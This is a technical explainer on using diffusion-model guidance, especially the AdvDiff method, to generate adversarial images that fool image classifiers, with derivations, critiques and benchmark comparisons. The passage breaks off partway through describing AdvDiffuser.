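# Steering diffusion models with a classifier's gradient to generate adversarial images

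## Diffusion sampling, classifier guidance and adversarial images

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. An image classifier is a network that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. The classifier's gradient measures how much a small change to each pixel would raise the score of a chosen class. Adding a small multiple of this gradient to the partly denoised image at each step steers the diffusion model towards that class. This is called classifier guidance when the chosen class is the one the image should show, and it is a standard way to improve generated images. Choosing a wrong class instead can produce an adversarial image, which people recognise correctly but the classifier does not. Researchers use such images to test how robust a classifier is.

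### Adversarial examples and the distance limit

In the classic case, an attacker takes a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes its pixels by amounts too small to notice until the label changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines a set $S$ of allowed changes to an image $x$. The set is usually a ball in some norm. An $\ell_\infty$ limit bounds the largest change to any single pixel value, an $\ell_2$ limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, and an $\ell_0$ limit the number of values that change. A common choice for photographs is $\ell_\infty \le 8/255$, or eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023), a paper on attacks with diffusion models, uses that limit for the conventional attacks in its comparison.

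The limit makes attacks comparable, and it also preserves the true label $y$. A photograph of a cat in which no pixel has changed by more than 8/255 is still a photograph of a cat, so nobody has to check the altered image by eye.

The standard attack under such a limit is projected gradient descent (PGD). Let $L(x, y)$ be the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives the true label less probability. The attacker repeats

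$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^{k}, y)\right).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient in each pixel, so every pixel moves by the step size $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the result back inside the limit. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label $y_a$ instead steps downhill on $L(x, y_a)$. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which is why PGD became the usual test of a defence. PGD is also the basis of adversarial training, a defence in which the classifier learns from attacked images with their correct labels. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks were over 89% accurate on the handwritten digits of MNIST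 and 46% accurate on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

### Unrestricted adversarial examples

A real attacker has no reason to respect a distance limit. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, note that an attacker could put stickers on an existing stop sign, but could also make a new one, with a different font or size, that people still read as a stop sign and a classifier does not. They argue that "all inputs that fool the classifier without confusing humans" are potential threats. They therefore define an unrestricted adversarial example without a distance limit, as any realistic image $x$ with $o(x) \neq f(x)$, where $f$ is the classifier and $o$ is human judgement. This definition includes small-perturbation attacks as a special case, as well as ordinary photographs that a classifier gets wrong, which Collins, French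 and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, call natural adversarial samples.

Dropping the limit removes the guarantee about the true label, so something else has to supply it. Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns a random vector $z$ into an image in a single pass. Their version, an AC-GAN, also takes a class label, so $g(z, y)$ should be an image of class $y$. They kept the trained generator fixed and searched over its input $z$, minimising a loss with three terms. The first falls as the classifier under attack assigns more probability to the wrong label. The second keeps $z$ near a random starting point, because otherwise the search might end at the same image every time. The third falls as a separate classifier inside the GAN assigns more probability to the intended class. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then labelled each image,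 and an image counted as a success only if the majority chose the intended class.

They first attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which come with a proven limit on how often attacks using small perturbations can succeed. For changes of up to 0.1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the limits were 35.0% and 5.8%. The GAN search succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time. They point out that this does not refute the proofs, which never covered images made from scratch. Human labellers also did not reliably confirm the intended class for every digit; for the digit 1, they confirmed it for only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images. Against networks with adversarial training, the search succeeded at least 84% of the time on all three datasets, while the best published small-perturbation attack on the MNIST network succeeded 10.4% of the time. The images also fooled some classifiers that the search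 had not used, but at most 37.0% of the time. When people were shown a generated image beside a real one, they picked out the generated one in 76.8% of trials for one of the certified classifiers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They picked out PGD's images in 92.9% of trials when its perturbation limit was raised far enough for it to succeed about as often as the search.

Later work found weaknesses in searching a GAN for adversarial images. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that adversarial training quickly defends a classifier against this search. Because the generator stays fixed, the search finds few adversarial images once the classifier labels the generator's images correctly. The networks in the 2018 experiments had trained only against small perturbations. Dai and colleagues object that a GAN's input has few dimensions and that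 the generator is very sensitive to it. A change in $z$ large enough to fool the classifier may distort the picture, or turn it into a picture of another class, which the classifier then labels correctly. They argue for using a diffusion model instead because it works on many more dimensions and takes many steps, so the attacker can spread the change out.

### Sampling from a diffusion model

Training begins with a forward process that destroys images. In the version of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, step $t$ shrinks the image slightly and adds Gaussian noise of variance $\beta_t$. With $\alpha_t = 1 - \beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product of all the $\alpha$s up to step $t$, one can jump from the clean image $x_0$ to any noise level at once:

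$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

"Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" uses $T = 1000$ steps, with $\beta_t$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. By the last step, the weight on the original image is about 0.006, so $x_T$ is effectively noise.

A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ then learns to predict the noise in $x_t$, with the squared error as its loss. Given this prediction, one can solve the formula above for $x_0$ and obtain a denoised estimate of the finished image from any noisy step:

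$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Early in sampling this estimate is usually poorer than the image that the full sequence of steps produces.

The reverse process starts from pure noise $x_T$ and repeats one small denoising step until it reaches $x_0$:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon, \qquad \mu(x_t) = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad b_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}}.$$

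The mean $\mu(x_t)$ is slightly cleaner than $x_t$, and the second term adds a little fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$. Ho and colleagues fixed $\sigma_t$ in advance and got similar results from the two values they tried. This random sampler is called DDPM, after their model.

DDPM sampling is slow because the network has to run once per step. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network supports a whole family of samplers that differ in $\sigma_t$. DDPM is one member. Setting $\sigma_t = 0$ gives DDIM:

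$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t).$$

At each step, the sampler estimates the finished image and then adds the predicted noise back at the next lower noise level. It adds no new randomness, so the starting noise $x_T$ alone determines the image. The sampler can also skip most of the steps, and in experiments it produced good images 10 to 50 times faster than DDPM. Because sampling is deterministic, an attacker can generate one image with the attack and one without it from the same $x_T$, and any difference between them is due to the attack alone.

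The process can run on pixels or on a compressed version of them. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first train an encoder that maps an image to a smaller array, the latent, and a decoder that maps it back. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 256 × 256 image becomes a 32 × 32 grid. The diffusion model learns and samples entirely in this latent space, and the decoder then turns the final latent into pixels in one pass. This takes much less computation than working on pixels; they report that training the strongest pixel-space models took 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor. But it complicates an attack, because an ordinary classifier takes pixels. The attacker has to decode the latent before classifying it and carry the gradient back through the decoder.

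Papers in this field judge the resulting images with a few standard measures:

- Fréchet Inception distance (FID), from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones by the statistics of their features in a trained Inception network. Lower is better, and a single image has no FID.
- LPIPS, from Zhang, Isola and Efros (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, measures how different two images look, by the distance between their activations in a trained network.
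- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images by local brightness, contrast and structure. Identical images score 1.

None of them measures whether an image shows the intended class.

### Classifier guidance from Bayes' rule

The sampler so far produces images of no particular class. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steer it toward a label $y$ with a separate classifier. The aim is to draw each $x_{t-1}$ from the distribution that takes the label into account, and Bayes' rule gives

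$$p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, y) = \frac{p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\;p(y \mid x_{t-1}, x_t)}{p(y \mid x_t)}.$$

Two simplifications follow. The noisier image $x_t$ carries no information about the label beyond what $x_{t-1}$ already contains, so $p(y \mid x_{t-1}, x_t) = p(y \mid x_{t-1})$. The denominator does not depend on $x_{t-1}$ and acts as a constant. What remains is the ordinary denoising step multiplied by the classifier's probability for $y$:

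$$p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, y) \propto p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\;p(y \mid x_{t-1}).$$

The first factor is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. The second is a neural network, and nobody can sample from the product exactly. But when the steps are small, $x_{t-1}$ almost certainly lies close to $\mu$, and over so short a distance the logarithm of the classifier's probability is nearly a straight line:

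$$\log p(y \mid x_{t-1}) \approx \text{constant} + g \cdot (x_{t-1} - \mu), \qquad g = \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\big|_{x = \mu}.$$

Adding this to the logarithm of the Gaussian and completing the square gives

$$-\frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + g \cdot (x_{t-1} - \mu) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - (\mu + \sigma_t^2 g)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The right-hand side is the logarithm of the same Gaussian with its mean moved by $\sigma_t^2 g$. Dhariwal and Nichol also multiply the gradient by a guidance scale $s$, which amounts to raising the classifier's probability to the power $s$ and renormalising. The guided step is then

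$$x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t) + s\,\sigma_t^2\,g + \sigma_t\,\epsilon.$$

The push in any one step is small, and the effect comes from many pushes in a consistent direction. For example, if $\sigma_t = 0.1$ and the gradient at some pixel is 2, then at $s = 1$ that pixel's mean moves by 0.02, a fifth of the standard deviation of the random noise in the same step.

DDIM needs a different form, because with $\sigma_t = 0$ the added term vanishes. There the correction goes into the predicted noise. Up to a factor of $-1/\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}$, that prediction estimates the gradient of $\log p(x_t)$, and by Bayes' rule the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x_t)$ simply adds to it. The sampler therefore runs as before with

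$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - s\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t).$$

The derivation gives $s = 1$, but in practice this was too weak for a diffusion model trained without labels. Dhariwal and Nichol found that at $s = 1$ their classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, yet the images did not look like that class. At $s = 10$ the probability rose to nearly 100%, the images became convincing, and FID on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, improved from 33.0 to 12.0. An image that a classifier gives a 50% probability of being a corgi, but that does not look like one to a person, is already close to an adversarial example. The failure at $s = 1$ occurred even with a classifier trained on noisy images for guidance, and the classifiers that people want to attack generally lack that training.

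### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, observed that classifier guidance can be read as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the guiding classifier. They asked whether its good FID scores came partly from this, given that FID itself relies on a classifier's features. Their alternative uses no classifier at all. During training they hide the class label at random, so that one network learns to predict the noise both with the label, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y)$, and without it, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$. (The step number $t$ is still an input.) During sampling they exaggerate the difference between the two:

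$$\tilde\epsilon = (1 + w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t).$$

At $w = 0$ this is the plain class-conditional model, and larger values give images that are more typical of the class and less varied. Some papers write the same rule as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t) + w\,(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t))$, where $w$ is larger by one. Again by Bayes' rule, $p(x_t \mid y)/p(x_t)$ is proportional to $p(y \mid x_t)$, so the difference between the two predictions acts like a classifier's gradient, though it need not be the gradient of any actual classifier. In an attack, classifier-free guidance can keep the image in its true class without using the classifier under test.

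### From guidance to attack

The attack changes one thing in classifier guidance. The gradient is now that of a wrong label $y_a$, the adversarial label, and it comes from the target classifier $f$ instead of a helper trained for the sampler. In Dai and colleagues' version, which has a derivation of its own, the diffusion model denoises toward the true label $y$ with classifier-free guidance, and after each step the attacker adds

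$$s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}} \log p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1}).$$

This term is the adversarial guidance. It has the same form as the shift that Dhariwal and Nichol used to make a corgi look more like a corgi, and nothing in the formula prevents it from adding visible features of the wrong class to the image. Whether it does depends largely on the classifier. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) point out in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* that following an ordinary classifier's gradient toward a class tends to produce imperceptible, meaningless changes, whereas the gradient of an adversarially trained classifier adds visible features of the class. They consider the imperceptible changes a defect because they want better images, but an attacker wants to change the classifier's output without altering the visible content.

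The method assumes white-box access. The attacker must be able to run the diffusion model step by step and differentiate the target classifier's output with respect to its input, which in practice requires the classifier's weights. A service that returns only labels does not provide that gradient. An attacker without it can use the gradient of a surrogate classifier, but the finished image may not fool the target. Someone testing the robustness of their own classifier normally has the weights, so the assumption is usually easy to meet.

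## Adding the gradient of a wrong label at each step

AdvDiff, which Dai and colleagues presented at the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV), turns classifier guidance into an attack with very few changes. It uses a conditional diffusion model, one that accepts a class label, without retraining it. The attacker intervenes only during sampling, adding adversarial guidance after every denoising step, then shifting the starting noise after a complete run and sampling again. A survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), classifies the method as classifier guidance during reverse sampling.

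### The sampling loop

The attacker chooses a true label $y$, an adversarial label $y_a$ and a number of complete runs $N$. Three scales control the strength of the pushes: $w$ for classifier-free guidance, $s$ for adversarial guidance and $a$ for the shift of the starting noise. The procedure is then:

1. Draw the starting noise $x_T$ from a standard Gaussian.
2. At step $t$, compute the classifier-free noise prediction $\tilde\epsilon$ with scale $w$, which favours the true label.
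3. Take an ordinary denoising step with $\tilde\epsilon$ to obtain $x_{t-1}$.
4. Run the target classifier on $x_{t-1}$, compute the gradient of its log-probability for the wrong label, and move the image along it:

$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\,g_{t-1}, \qquad g_{t-1} = \nabla_x \log p_f(y_a \mid x)\big|_{x = x_{t-1}}.$$

5. Continue from $x^*_{t-1}$, repeating lines 2 to 4 until the finished image $x_0$.
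6. Classify $x_0$, and keep it if the answer is $y_a$.
7. Move $x_T$ along the gradient of $\log p_f(y_a \mid x_0)$ and begin the next run at line 2.

Lines 2 and 3 do not use the target classifier, so the diffusion model alone supplies the true class. The published listing completes all $N$ runs even after one succeeds, and each new success overwrites the previous one. The attacker therefore gets the last successful image, which may not be the best-looking one.

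### Deriving the step

*Supplementary Materials for AdvDiff*, by Dai, Liang and Xiao, derives line 4 from Bayes' rule by the same steps as classifier guidance, with $y_a$ as the label and the target classifier in place of the helper. A first-order expansion around the denoising mean $\mu(x_t)$ again gives a Gaussian with the same variance as the ordinary step, but with mean $\mu(x_t) + \sigma_t^2 \nabla \log p_f(y_a \mid \mu(x_t))$. Because of several approximations, the method does not sample exactly from the images that show $y$ and fool the classifier.

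The derivation assumes that the two labels are independent given the noisy image. The denoising distribution already favours $y$, and multiplying it by a separate factor for $y_a$ is correct only if $p(x_t, y, y_a) = p(y \mid x_t)\,p(y_a \mid x_t)\,p(x_t)$, which Collins and colleagues state as an assumption. If $y_a$ means the classifier's prediction on the finished image, the assumption fails for any reasonably accurate classifier, because knowing that a half-denoised image will become a cat makes the prediction "dog" less likely.

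The method also uses the target classifier to estimate the probability of $y_a$ given a noisy image, although the classifier has usually not been trained on such images.

The first-order expansion is accurate only if the classifier's log-probability is nearly linear over the width of one denoising step. Dhariwal and Nichol justify this assumption in the limit of infinitely many steps, where the variance of each step goes to zero. A real sampler takes a few hundred steps, so the expansion's accuracy depends on how quickly the classifier's gradient changes.

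The scale $s$ is then added by hand, as in classifier guidance. Dai and colleagues use 0.5 and 0.7, below the 1 that follows from Bayes' rule and far below the 10 that Dhariwal and Nichol needed for an unconditional model. An attacker does not want the adversarial class to become visible, so a low scale is fine as long as the classifier's prediction changes.

The derivation uses the gradient at the mean $\mu(x_t)$, but the algorithm computes it at the sampled image $x_{t-1}$, which includes the noise added at that step. Dai and colleagues argue that the two points should be close enough in a stable sampler that the difference doesn't matter.

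In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of step differently, based on earlier work by Zhang and others. They weight the finished image by the classifier's probability for the wrong label raised to a power $c$, and spread that weight evenly over the $T$ steps. This shifts the mean of each step by $\sigma_t^2 (c/T)$ times the gradient, so $c/T$ replaces $s$. They apply the classifier to the denoised estimate instead of the noisy image. Their target returns only probabilities, so they estimate the update from repeated queries.

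### One step in numbers

Suppose that $\sigma_t = 0.1$, $s = 0.7$ and the gradient at some pixel is 5, a value chosen for illustration. The adversarial guidance moves that pixel by

$$0.1^2 \times 0.7 \times 5 = 0.035,$$

while the random noise in the same step has a standard deviation of 0.1. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as in the original DDPM, the push is about 4.5 of the 255 brightness steps and the noise about 13. Nobody could pick out the push by looking at a single step.

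Over many steps, a consistent push outgrows the noise, because the noise partly cancels. After $n$ steps with the same gradient, the pushes add up to $0.035n$ and the noise to about $0.1\sqrt{n}$. The two are equal after roughly eight steps, and after 50 steps the pushes total 1.75 and the noise about 0.71. In practice the denoiser removes part of both, and the gradient changes as the image forms, so the actual sums are smaller.

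The last approximation works only if the classifier's gradient points in much the same direction at $x_{t-1}$ as at the mean, and the derivation does not establish that. With the same numbers, $x_{t-1}$ lies about 0.1 per pixel from the mean. This distance is almost three times the size of the push and exceeds the usual attack limit of 8/255, which is 0.063 on this scale.

For a given gradient, the factor $\sigma_t^2$ makes the push strongest early in sampling. In the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, $\sigma_t$ falls to 0.1 about halfway through and to 0.01 at the last step. A gradient of 5 would move the pixel by 35% of the noise at the halfway point, but by only 3.5% of the noise, or 0.00035, at the last step.

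### The DDIM version

DDIM adds no noise, so $\sigma_t = 0$ and the push in line 4 would vanish. The supplement therefore changes the predicted noise instead, again as in ordinary classifier guidance:

$$\hat\epsilon = \tilde\epsilon - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t} \log p_f(y_a \mid x_t).$$

The sampler then takes its usual DDIM step with $\hat\epsilon$. Here the gradient comes from $x_t$, before the step, and not from $x_{t-1}$ after it. Substituting $\hat\epsilon$ into the DDIM formula shows that the result is still a small push along the gradient. The step gives the same $x_{t-1}$ as before plus $C_t \nabla_{x_t} \log p_f(y_a \mid x_t)$, where

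$$C_t = \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}(1 - \bar\alpha_t)}{\bar\alpha_t}} - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_{t-1}}\right).$$

When the steps are small, $C_t$ is close to $\beta_t/2$, about half of the factor $\sigma_t^2 = \beta_t$ in the DDPM version.

The listing omits the guidance scale $s$, and the only explanation, in the text below it, is that the attacker can replace the constant $C$ with the scale. This makes the reported setting of 0.7 hard to interpret. For a step with $\beta_t = 0.01$, $C_t$ is about 0.005. Multiplying it by 0.7 gives a factor of 0.0035, while replacing it with 0.7 makes the factor 200 times as large and constant across noise levels. Anyone reproducing the attack has to check whether their code multiplies $C_t$ by the scale or replaces it.

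An attacker can also run DDIM and add the wrong label's gradient after each step, as Chen and colleagues do. This removes the need for the approximation about $x_{t-1}$ and $\mu(x_t)$ because, as they point out, a deterministic step lands exactly on its mean.

### Shifting the initial noise

Line 7 is what the paper calls noise sampling guidance, and initial-noise guidance is a plainer name for it. After a run, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the finished image and adds it to the starting noise:

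$$x_T \leftarrow x_T + a\,\bar\sigma_T^2\,g_0, \qquad g_0 = \nabla_x \log p_f(y_a \mid x)\big|_{x = x_0}, \qquad \bar\sigma_T^2 = 1 - \bar\alpha_T \approx 1.$$

Using $x_0$ is appealing because it is clean, so the classifier's gradient there is reliable, while its gradient at a noisy step may not be. The DDIM listing omits the factor $\bar\sigma_T^2$, which makes almost no difference because the factor is so close to 1.

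The derivation repeats the argument for a single step, with one jump from $x_0$ to $x_T$ in place of the small step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$. It writes

$$p(x_T \mid y_a) = p(x_T \mid x_0)\,\exp\bigl(\log p(y_a \mid x_T) - \log p(y_a \mid x_0)\bigr)$$

and replaces the difference in the exponent by $(x_T - x_0) \cdot \nabla_{x_0} \log p_f(y_a \mid x_0)$, a first-order expansion around $x_T = x_0$. Such an expansion is accurate only when the two points are close together, and these are about as far apart as two points in the process can be. By the measurement of Ho and colleagues, $x_T$ differs from pure Gaussian noise by only about 0.00001 bits per dimension, so it keeps practically nothing of the image. The typical difference between them is at least 1 per pixel, compared with 0.01 to 0.14 for a single denoising step.

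The expansion fails badly. For example, if a 28 × 28 digit has a gradient of size 5 at each of its 784 pixels, then for random noise $x_T$ the linear formula predicts changes in the log-probability with a standard deviation of $5\sqrt{784} = 140$. About half of the time, the predicted log-probability is above 0, which is impossible.

Dhariwal and Nichol had already noted that, strictly speaking, the starting noise should depend on the label, but that after enough noising $x_T$ is nearly Gaussian whatever the label. By their argument, the correct shift to the starting noise is close to zero.

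DDIM offers another possible justification, because the starting noise $x_T$ determines the image, and some choices of $x_T$ produce images that fool the classifier. Finding them by gradient would require differentiating with respect to $x_T$, through every denoising step. AdvDiff instead takes the gradient at $x_0$ and adds it to $x_T$ unchanged, as if changing a pixel of $x_T$ changed the same pixel of $x_0$ by the same amount. This may still help, since the layouts of the noise and the image are related, but it is a heuristic and does not follow from Bayes' rule.

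The shift can also be large. With $a = 0.5$ and a gradient of 5, it adds 2.5 to noise whose standard deviation is 1. Dai and colleagues show that at $a = 10$ the shifted noise produces noisy images. The gradient shrinks once the classifier is confident of $y_a$, so the largest shifts come after failed runs.

The formula and the listing also differ in what the attacker shifts. In the formula, the attacker noises $x_0$ afresh and adds the gradient to the result. In the listing, the attacker adds the gradient to the old $x_T$. Fresh noise would give a largely new image, while the old noise gives a variation on the previous one. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) reuses both of AdvDiff's techniques with a pixel-space diffusion model, and its formula and listing differ in the same way.

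The experiments suggest that initial-noise guidance contributes less to the attack than per-step guidance. Dai and colleagues found that more runs raised the success rate but lowered image quality, and that per-step guidance already succeeded so often that a small $N$ was enough. Huang and Tang used three runs and found that the scale of the noise shift had less effect than the scale of the per-step guidance. With DDPM, some of the gain from a larger $N$ may come from having more attempts rather than from the shift, because every run draws new random noise at each step.

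### Experiments on MNIST and ImageNet

Dai and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with a DDPM that works directly on pixels, using 500 steps, $N = 10$, $s = 0.5$ and $a = 1$. On ImageNet they used a latent diffusion model with DDIM, 200 steps, $N = 5$, $s = 0.7$ and $a = 0.5$. The guidance on ImageNet therefore changed latents rather than pixels. They chose the latent model for reproducibility and because a simple DDPM performed poorly on ImageNet.

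On MNIST, AdvDiff fooled an undefended LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, 94.2% of the time and an undefended ResNet-18 92.1% of the time. Searching a GAN's input succeeded 88.5% and 85.6% of the time, respectively. Ordinary PGD did better than both, at 99.8% and 99.3%, so these results give no reason to use a diffusion model against an undefended digit classifier.

On ImageNet, AdvDiff succeeded 99.8% of the time against an undefended ResNet-50 and 99.9% against a WideResNet-50-2. Dai and colleagues compared it with three other kinds of attack. AutoAttack is a standard set of small-perturbation attacks, which they ran on images from the same diffusion model with perturbations limited to 8/255. DiffAttack uses a diffusion model to alter an existing image. AdvDiffuser runs a small PGD attack inside each denoising step, and they had to write their own version of it. The figures below are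 also from Dai and colleagues.

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Seconds per image | FID | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (latent diffusion model) | – | – | 12.3 | – | – |
| AdvDiff | 99.8% | 9.2 | 16.2 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5% | 9.6 | 22.8 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| DiffAttack | 92.8% | 28.2 | 20.5 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4% | 38.6 | 26.8 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| GAN search (BigGAN) | 96.8% | 11.2 | 25.4 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
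| AutoAttack | 95.1% | 0.5 | 26.5 | 0.72 | 0.21 |

AdvDiff needs only one classifier gradient per step. It was about four times as fast as AdvDiffuser, although the listing implies five runs of 200 denoising steps, or 1,000 in total, for each image.

Line 6 of the algorithm keeps an image only if the classifier outputs $y_a$, but Dai and colleagues measured every attack's success rate under untargeted settings, where any wrong top answer counts. Huang and Tang, who study targeted attacks, report lower rates for AdvDiff, at 92.1% on ResNet-50 and between 90.1% and 94.7% on VGG-19, Inception-v3 and a vision transformer. The stricter goal may explain part of the difference. Huang and Tang's own attack reached 97.6% on ResNet-50, which indicates that per-step guidance also works on ImageNet in pixel space, although their method can copy in parts of a real photograph.

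### The untargeted variant

AdvDiff normally needs a particular wrong label, and Dai and colleagues report that naming one worked better than asking for any misclassification. They also tested a variant without one, AdvDiff-Untargeted, because its images fool other classifiers more often. It replaces the gradient toward $y_a$ by

$$-\nabla_{x_{t-1}} \log p_f(y \mid x_{t-1}),$$

so each push lowers the classifier's probability for the true label. On the undefended ResNet-50 it succeeded about as often as the targeted version, at 99.5%, but FID rose from 16.2 to 22.8. Dai and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to sampling from a "negative distribution" that the ordinary diffusion process does not follow.

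The gradients suggest a more specific reason. Let $z_k$ be the classifier's raw score for class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. The targeted push is proportional to

$$\nabla \log p_f(y_a \mid x) = \nabla z_{y_a} - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k.$$

The targeted push, $\nabla z_{y_a} - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$, fades as $p_{y_a}$ approaches 1, so the attack weakens once it has succeeded. The untargeted push is $\sum_k p_k \nabla z_k - \nabla z_y$, which is near zero while the classifier gives the true label $y$ a probability close to 1. Once the classifier gives nearly all the probability to another class $c$, the untargeted push becomes $\nabla z_c - \nabla z_y$. It then continues at full strength, opposing the diffusion model's pull toward $y$.

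Applying Bayes' rule to the event "the classifier does not predict $y$" would avoid this. The push would then be the gradient of $\log(1 - p_f(y \mid x))$, which equals the untargeted push multiplied by $p_y/(1 - p_y)$, a factor that goes to zero after a success. The variant that Dai and colleagues tested lacks this factor.

### Whether ordinary sampling stays undisturbed

Dai and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for inserting PGD steps into the diffusion process, and aim to build an attack "without affecting the benign diffusion process". This cannot literally be true, since every guided step has a different mean from the unguided one. The link to classifier guidance provides no guarantee either because, as Collins and colleagues point out, guided sampling in general departs from the true reverse process and loses the theoretical assurance of converging to the intended distribution,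 even though the images often look better.

AdvDiff's guidance raised FID from 12.3 to 16.2, and searching BigGAN raised that model's FID from 19.3 to 25.4. Both are increases of 31%, although Dai and colleagues present damage to image quality as a particular weakness of GANs. AdvDiff has a clearer advantage in precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones. Precision fell from 0.94 to 0.90 with AdvDiff and from 0.95 to 0.81 with the BigGAN search. An adversarial pattern can also raise FID by changing the Inception network's features without changing what a person sees.

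AdvDiff's LPIPS of 0.03 and SSIM of 0.96 indicate very small changes to individual images. The other values in those two columns may be unreliable, because an attack that changes no pixel by more than 8/255 should score much better than the LPIPS of 0.72 and SSIM of 0.21 given for AutoAttack. Its outputs may have been compared with images other than the ones it altered. In an example with a mushroom, Dai and colleagues found that AdvDiff's changes followed the object's outline, while AdvDiffuser altered the texture and DiffAttack changed the whole picture.

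Collins and colleagues generated images with and without this kind of guidance and found that they differed by little more than a conventional small perturbation. If the changes are this small, the word "unrestricted" describes the method better than its output. The researchers suggest that the diffusion model keeps the image near natural ones while the classifier's gradient moves it to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong, usually very close by. On this view, AdvDiff makes a new image and applies a small-perturbation attack to it in the same process.

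Image quality looked worse in an independent test. In *VENOM*, Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025) rebuilt AdvDiff on Stable Diffusion, a latent model that takes text prompts, and generated 2,330 images from 466 ImageNet class names. The attack fooled ResNet-50 in 98.80% of cases, close to the original result. But even without an attack, ResNet-50 classified only 72% of the generated images correctly, so the attack does not cause every wrong answer.

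Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues measured FID against unguided images from the same model, so it directly tests whether an attack disturbs sampling, and an attack that changed nothing would score 0. AdvDiff scored 34.25, the worst of the four attacks they compared, and they describe strong distortions in some of its images. But its SSIM of 0.85 and LPIPS of 0.08 were better than those of every other attack except their own, VENOM. These results would make sense if most images changed very little and a minority were badly damaged. In a separate test that started from existing photographs, they judged the untargeted variant's images too degraded to count as valid.

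AdvDiffuser's results also differed between the two papers. In this test, its FID of 21.34 was better than AdvDiff's, but it fooled ResNet-50 only 31.38% of the time, compared with 95.4% in Dai and colleagues' test. Both groups were promoting competing methods, and each tested its own reimplementation of AdvDiffuser. Different settings probably account for much of the disagreement. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that AdvDiff is sensitive to $s$ and $a$ and that each diffusion model needs its own values. On a second diffusion model, AdvDiff still had a high success rate against an undefended classifier, but its loss of image quality was no longer small.

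## Running a small bounded attack inside each denoising step

*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) runs a short PGD attack on the partly denoised image after every denoising step, and the diffusion model then continues from the attacked version. Like AdvDiff, the method uses a pretrained diffusion model and needs the target classifier's gradient. It can generate an image from scratch or one that resembles a reference image that the attacker supplies.

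### The denoising and attack loop

To make an image from scratch, the attacker chooses only the true label $y$, because any wrong answer from the classifier counts as a success. The procedure is:

1. Draw the starting noise $x_T$ from a standard Gaussian.
2. At step $t$, take one denoising step with $y$ as the label, and call the result $z_0$.
3. Classify the current image $z_i$. If the answer is not $y$, go to line 5.
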